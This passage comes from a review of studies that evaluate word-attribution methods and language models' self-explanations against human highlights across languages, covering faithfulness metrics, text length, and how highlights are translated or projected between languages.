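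In one of the two checks on the dataset, Zaman and Belinkov ran saliency on the translations and compared the scores with the projected highlights. Mean average precision ranged from 0.54 in Chinese to 0.93 in Thai, with 1.00 in English, where saliency was compared with its own output. This measures how consistent saliency is across translations, not whether people would choose the same words. The Thai result is suspiciously high for a language in which the models performed poorly. If the software split Thai only at spaces, each sentence would have very few "words", and most of them would contain something highlighted.

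The other check involved people, who corrected the highlights of 30 sentence pairs in each of four languages.

| Language | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| English | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Turkish | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Arabic | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.68 |

The annotators were the two researchers and a colleague. They edited existing highlights instead of marking clean texts, which probably raised agreement because people tend to leave acceptable suggestions alone. The Russian score also shows how much the annotator matters. The Russian highlights are projected from the English ones, so they are unlikely to be better in general, but they scored higher. Either the Russian annotator corrected less, or the 30 examples happened to be easier.

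### How the attribution methods ranked

Zaman and Belinkov also compared eight attribution methods. They measured plausibility by mean average precision against the human highlights in e-SNLI, and faithfulness by their test of agreement across translations. Because e-SNLI is in English, the plausibility ranking covers only English. Gradient methods give each word hundreds of scores, one for each number in its representation. For the results in the table, they combined these scores by taking the square root of the sum of their squares.

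| Method | Plausibility | Faithfulness across translations |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Input times gradient | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Occlusion | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| Activation | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| LIME | 0.41 | 0.04 |

The first two rows of the table are identical to more decimal places than shown, so it probably compares seven distinct methods. Guided backpropagation differs from saliency only in how it treats ReLU, which BERT-type models normally replace with a smoother function.

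Zaman and Belinkov conclude that gradient methods are usually more plausible and more faithful than perturbation methods. But how the scores were combined had a larger effect than the family of methods. Squaring removes minus signs, so a word that strongly opposes the label ranks as high as one that strongly supports it. When they averaged the scores instead, which keeps the signs, the plausibility of input times gradient fell from 0.65 to 0.40 and its faithfulness from 0.72 to 0.06, about the same as LIME's. LIME, occlusion and Shapley value sampling all keep their signs. Taking the absolute values of their scores would show how much of the gap is due to the difference in signs.

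LIME was also at a disadvantage because it used only 50 masked samples. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so its scores had ten times the error they would have had with 5,000, and noisy scores can't correlate well between two languages.

The activation method ranks second for faithfulness, which casts doubt on the measure. As used here, the method scores a word by the size of its numerical representation in the model's first layer, so it gives the same scores whichever label the model predicts. It probably does well because a word and its translation often have representations of similar size, for example when both are common. High agreement across translations therefore doesn't prove that an attribution is faithful.

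### What happens as texts get longer

*A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) covers much longer texts, though only in English. Brandl and Eberle asked four open language models with 7 to 12 billion parameters (Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral in the revised version) to classify a text and then list the words or passages that supported the answer. These lists are self-explanations, which the model writes itself, rather than post hoc attributions.

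The table shows how well the lists agreed with human highlights, measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Each of the last four rows is a question about whether a news article contains evidence of one sign of forced labour.

| Texts | Average tokens | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences from film reviews | 21 | Mostly 0.4–0.6 |
| Climate claims, each with five passages from Wikipedia | 200 | 0.12–0.24 |
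| News: abuse of vulnerability | 945 | 0.12–0.17 |
| News: abusive working and living conditions | 945 | 0.19–0.27 |
| News: excessive overtime | 945 | 0.21–0.48 |
| News: physical and sexual violence | 945 | 0.27–0.41 |

Agreement was highest on the shortest texts, and the researchers conclude that it depends strongly on text length and task complexity. The evidence for length is weak because length and task always changed together. The climate texts are about a fifth as long as the news articles but had lower agreement than two of the four news questions. Agreement varied almost as much among the news questions as across the whole table. Brandl and Eberle point out that the questions about overtime and violence have clear keywords, such as "hours" and "sexual", while the words marked for the other two mostly fit any article about labour.

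Disagreement between people explains part of the low score on the climate texts. Three annotators had an average kappa of only 0.36 with each other, and the models reached roughly a third to two thirds of that level. One example is the claim that the polar bear population has been growing, which gives no period or place. One of the passages for it mentions bears without specifying which kind.

To isolate the effect of length, researchers could cut the news articles down to the passages that people marked, then gradually add back the surrounding text. The question and the highlights would stay the same while the length changed.

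The study also includes 250 film review sentences translated into Danish and Italian. For an earlier project, two native speakers per language with linguistic training had highlighted words in the translations afresh, knowing the correct label. The models' lists mostly agreed with these highlights about as well as in English. The exceptions were Mistral, with a kappa of 0.32 in Danish and 0.31 in Italian, and Gemma, with 0.33 in Danish. Poor understanding of the texts probably doesn't explain the lower agreement, because Mistral's F1 for classifying the Danish sentences was 0.96. Since the translated texts are short and the long ones are in English, the study can't show whether length has a greater effect in other languages.

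### Self-explanations and post hoc attributions

Brandl and Eberle compared the models' lists with two post hoc methods, layer-wise relevance propagation and input times gradient, on the film reviews and news articles. They masked the selected words step by step and measured how far the model's preference for the correct answer fell. Masking the words from the models' own lists caused the steepest fall, especially over the first 5% to 10% of tokens masked.

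This comparison favours the lists. A list doesn't rank its words, so the researchers tested the words and masked those with the largest effect first, whereas the post hoc methods predicted the order without such tests. When the researchers masked the listed words in random order, the early steep fall disappeared. Ordering the top words of each post hoc attribution by the same tests would make the comparison fair.

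The post hoc attributions gave high scores to parts of the text that people would not mark. Their top tokens were often special markers that show the model where the text begins. On news articles, they also included the names of news agencies, dates, locations and the word "By" before an author's name. Function words such as "the" and "of" made up 12% to 25% of these top tokens, compared with 34% to 39% for the human highlights and 35% to 38% for the models' lists.

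The models may need the opening marker to process the text. If so, the attribution is faithful but gives the reader no information about the article. Before comparing an attribution with human highlights, researchers should therefore remove tokens that annotators never saw, but keep source names and dates because the model may rely on them.

### Explaining non-English texts in English

Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Interpretation*, tested what happens when a language model explains its prediction in a different language from the input, as might be needed when a company receives complaints in Hindi but its analysts read only English. Like Brandl and Eberle, they studied self-explanations. Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion) gave a label, copied one to three passages from the input as evidence, and then wrote a short explanation.

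The inputs were in Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali. The copied passages stayed in the input language, while the explanation was written in either that language or English. Both erasure tests use labels instead of probabilities. Comprehensiveness is the share of labels that change when the copied passages are removed, and sufficiency is the share that stay the same when only those passages are kept. Agreement is the token F1 between the copied passages and human highlights. The table gives the average change from explanations in the input language to explanations in English, over the four languages and two models.

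| Task | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Agreement with highlights | Agreement rose in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference between two sentences (e-SNLI) | −0.11 | +0.08 | +0.08 | 6 of 8 cases |
| Checking facts (FEVER) | −0.24 | +0.15 | +0.01 | 6 of 8 cases |
| Hate speech (HateXplain) | −0.08 | +0.06 | −0.02 | 4 of 8 cases |

Comprehensiveness fell in all 24 combinations of task, language and model, significantly in 19. The largest fall was for Qwen on Hindi fact-checking, from 0.58 to 0.10. Accuracy, however, changed by less than 0.01. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that asking for English often makes the evidence look more convincing while it becomes less important to the prediction. The evidence looks more convincing mainly in sentence inference, because the average gain in agreement on fact-checking is tiny.

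A simpler explanation may account for the second half. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency add up to between 0.85 and 1 in 47 of the study's 54 conditions, including those with English inputs. When one falls, the other rises by a similar amount. One would expect this if the model became less likely to change its label whichever words were masked. If the researchers reran the model with the same instructions, a request for English could have this effect without changing the choice of evidence. Masking the same number of random words under both instructions would distinguish between the two explanations.

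The results for English inputs are another reason for caution, because they show that comprehensiveness can be low even when the text and the explanation are in the same language. On fact-checking, Qwen's comprehensiveness was only 0.27 when both were in English. It was higher for all four other languages when the explanation was in the input language, ranging from 0.36 to 0.93.

For hate speech, Banerjee and colleagues suggest that English explanations lose slang and culturally specific cues. Their texts are a poor test of this because they were machine-translated from English, so any cues specific to Chinese or Bengali culture would have come from the translation program. Posts written by native speakers might show a larger effect or a different one.

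Three bilingual raters per language also judged how convincing the explanations were. Their ratings correlated with token agreement at 0.67, so overlap with human highlights was a fair but imperfect guide to what people found convincing.

The study doesn't show that post hoc attributions suffer in the same way. Occlusion explains the label directly and needs no written explanation. But if the label depends on the prompt, attributions may still differ between a prompt that asks for English and one that asks for Hindi.

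### Marking afresh, translating or projecting

The five studies obtained their highlights in different ways, and each way adds its own errors. For example, a German court decision might contain the sentence "Das Gericht wies die Beschwerde ab" ("The court rejected the appeal"). The verb is split into "wies" and "ab", with the object between them, so a German annotator might mark the whole phrase "wies die Beschwerde ab", while an English annotator might mark only "rejected".

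A perfect aligner projects "rejected" onto "wies" and "ab", which gives a token F1 of 0.67 against the German annotator's four words. If the aligner misses "ab", F1 falls to 0.40. Translating the highlighted word on its own may give "abgelehnt", a correct translation that doesn't occur in the sentence, so the highlight is lost and F1 is zero. An attribution method that matched the German annotator exactly would therefore score anywhere from 0 to 0.67, depending only on how the researchers transferred the English highlight.

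| Source of the highlights | Where used | Errors it adds |
|---|---|---|
| People mark original texts in each language | Santosh and colleagues, Bogaert and colleagues | Texts, annotators and the amount marked can differ between languages |
| People mark translated texts afresh | Brandl and Eberle (Danish and Italian) | Unnatural wording from translation, and different annotators for each language |
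| Software translates the human reasons and looks for the same words in the text | Banerjee and colleagues (sentence inference and fact-checking) | Mistranslations, and missed matches when the wording or grammatical form differs |
| Software projects highlights onto matching words | Zaman and Belinkov, Banerjee and colleagues (hate speech) | Wrong or missing links between words, and any errors in the original highlights |

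Marking original texts is the only approach that captures what native readers notice in natural writing, but it is the worst for comparing languages. The gap between 39% supporting items in French and 2% in Italian may reflect the cases, the experts' habits or their command of the language, and the Swiss data are not enough to separate these causes. Having people mark translations afresh keeps the content the same, which makes differences between languages easier to interpret. But the annotators still differ, and translated sentences may follow the original language more closely than natural ones would.

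How many highlighted words are lost in translation and matching depends on grammar. For sentence inference, Banerjee and colleagues translated explanations that people had written in English and kept the words that also occurred in the translated input. They matched 72% of the words in English, 65% in Chinese, 58% in Hindi, 52% in Bengali and 47% in Arabic. In their Arabic example, the explanation contains the noun for "the rain", but the input has the verb for "it was raining", so the two don't match. Low agreement in Arabic may therefore come from lost highlights. Comparing two explanations of the same Arabic texts is safer, because the highlights are equally incomplete for both.

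Much of this loss was avoidable. The e-SNLI dataset also contains words that people highlighted directly, which Zaman and Belinkov used for their plausibility test. Projecting those highlights would have avoided the search for matching words, though not alignment errors.

Projection takes the least annotation work to cover many languages, but it assumes that readers of every language would choose the words corresponding to the English highlights. It works especially poorly when one word corresponds to several. If an English annotator marks only "not" in "I did not like it", the aligner must highlight either the whole Turkish word "beğenmedim" or nothing.

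Researchers can measure these errors by asking two native speakers of each language to mark a sample of the translated texts without seeing the transferred highlights. They can then compare the speakers' marks with each other to see how much people agree, and with the transferred highlights to see how much is lost in the transfer.
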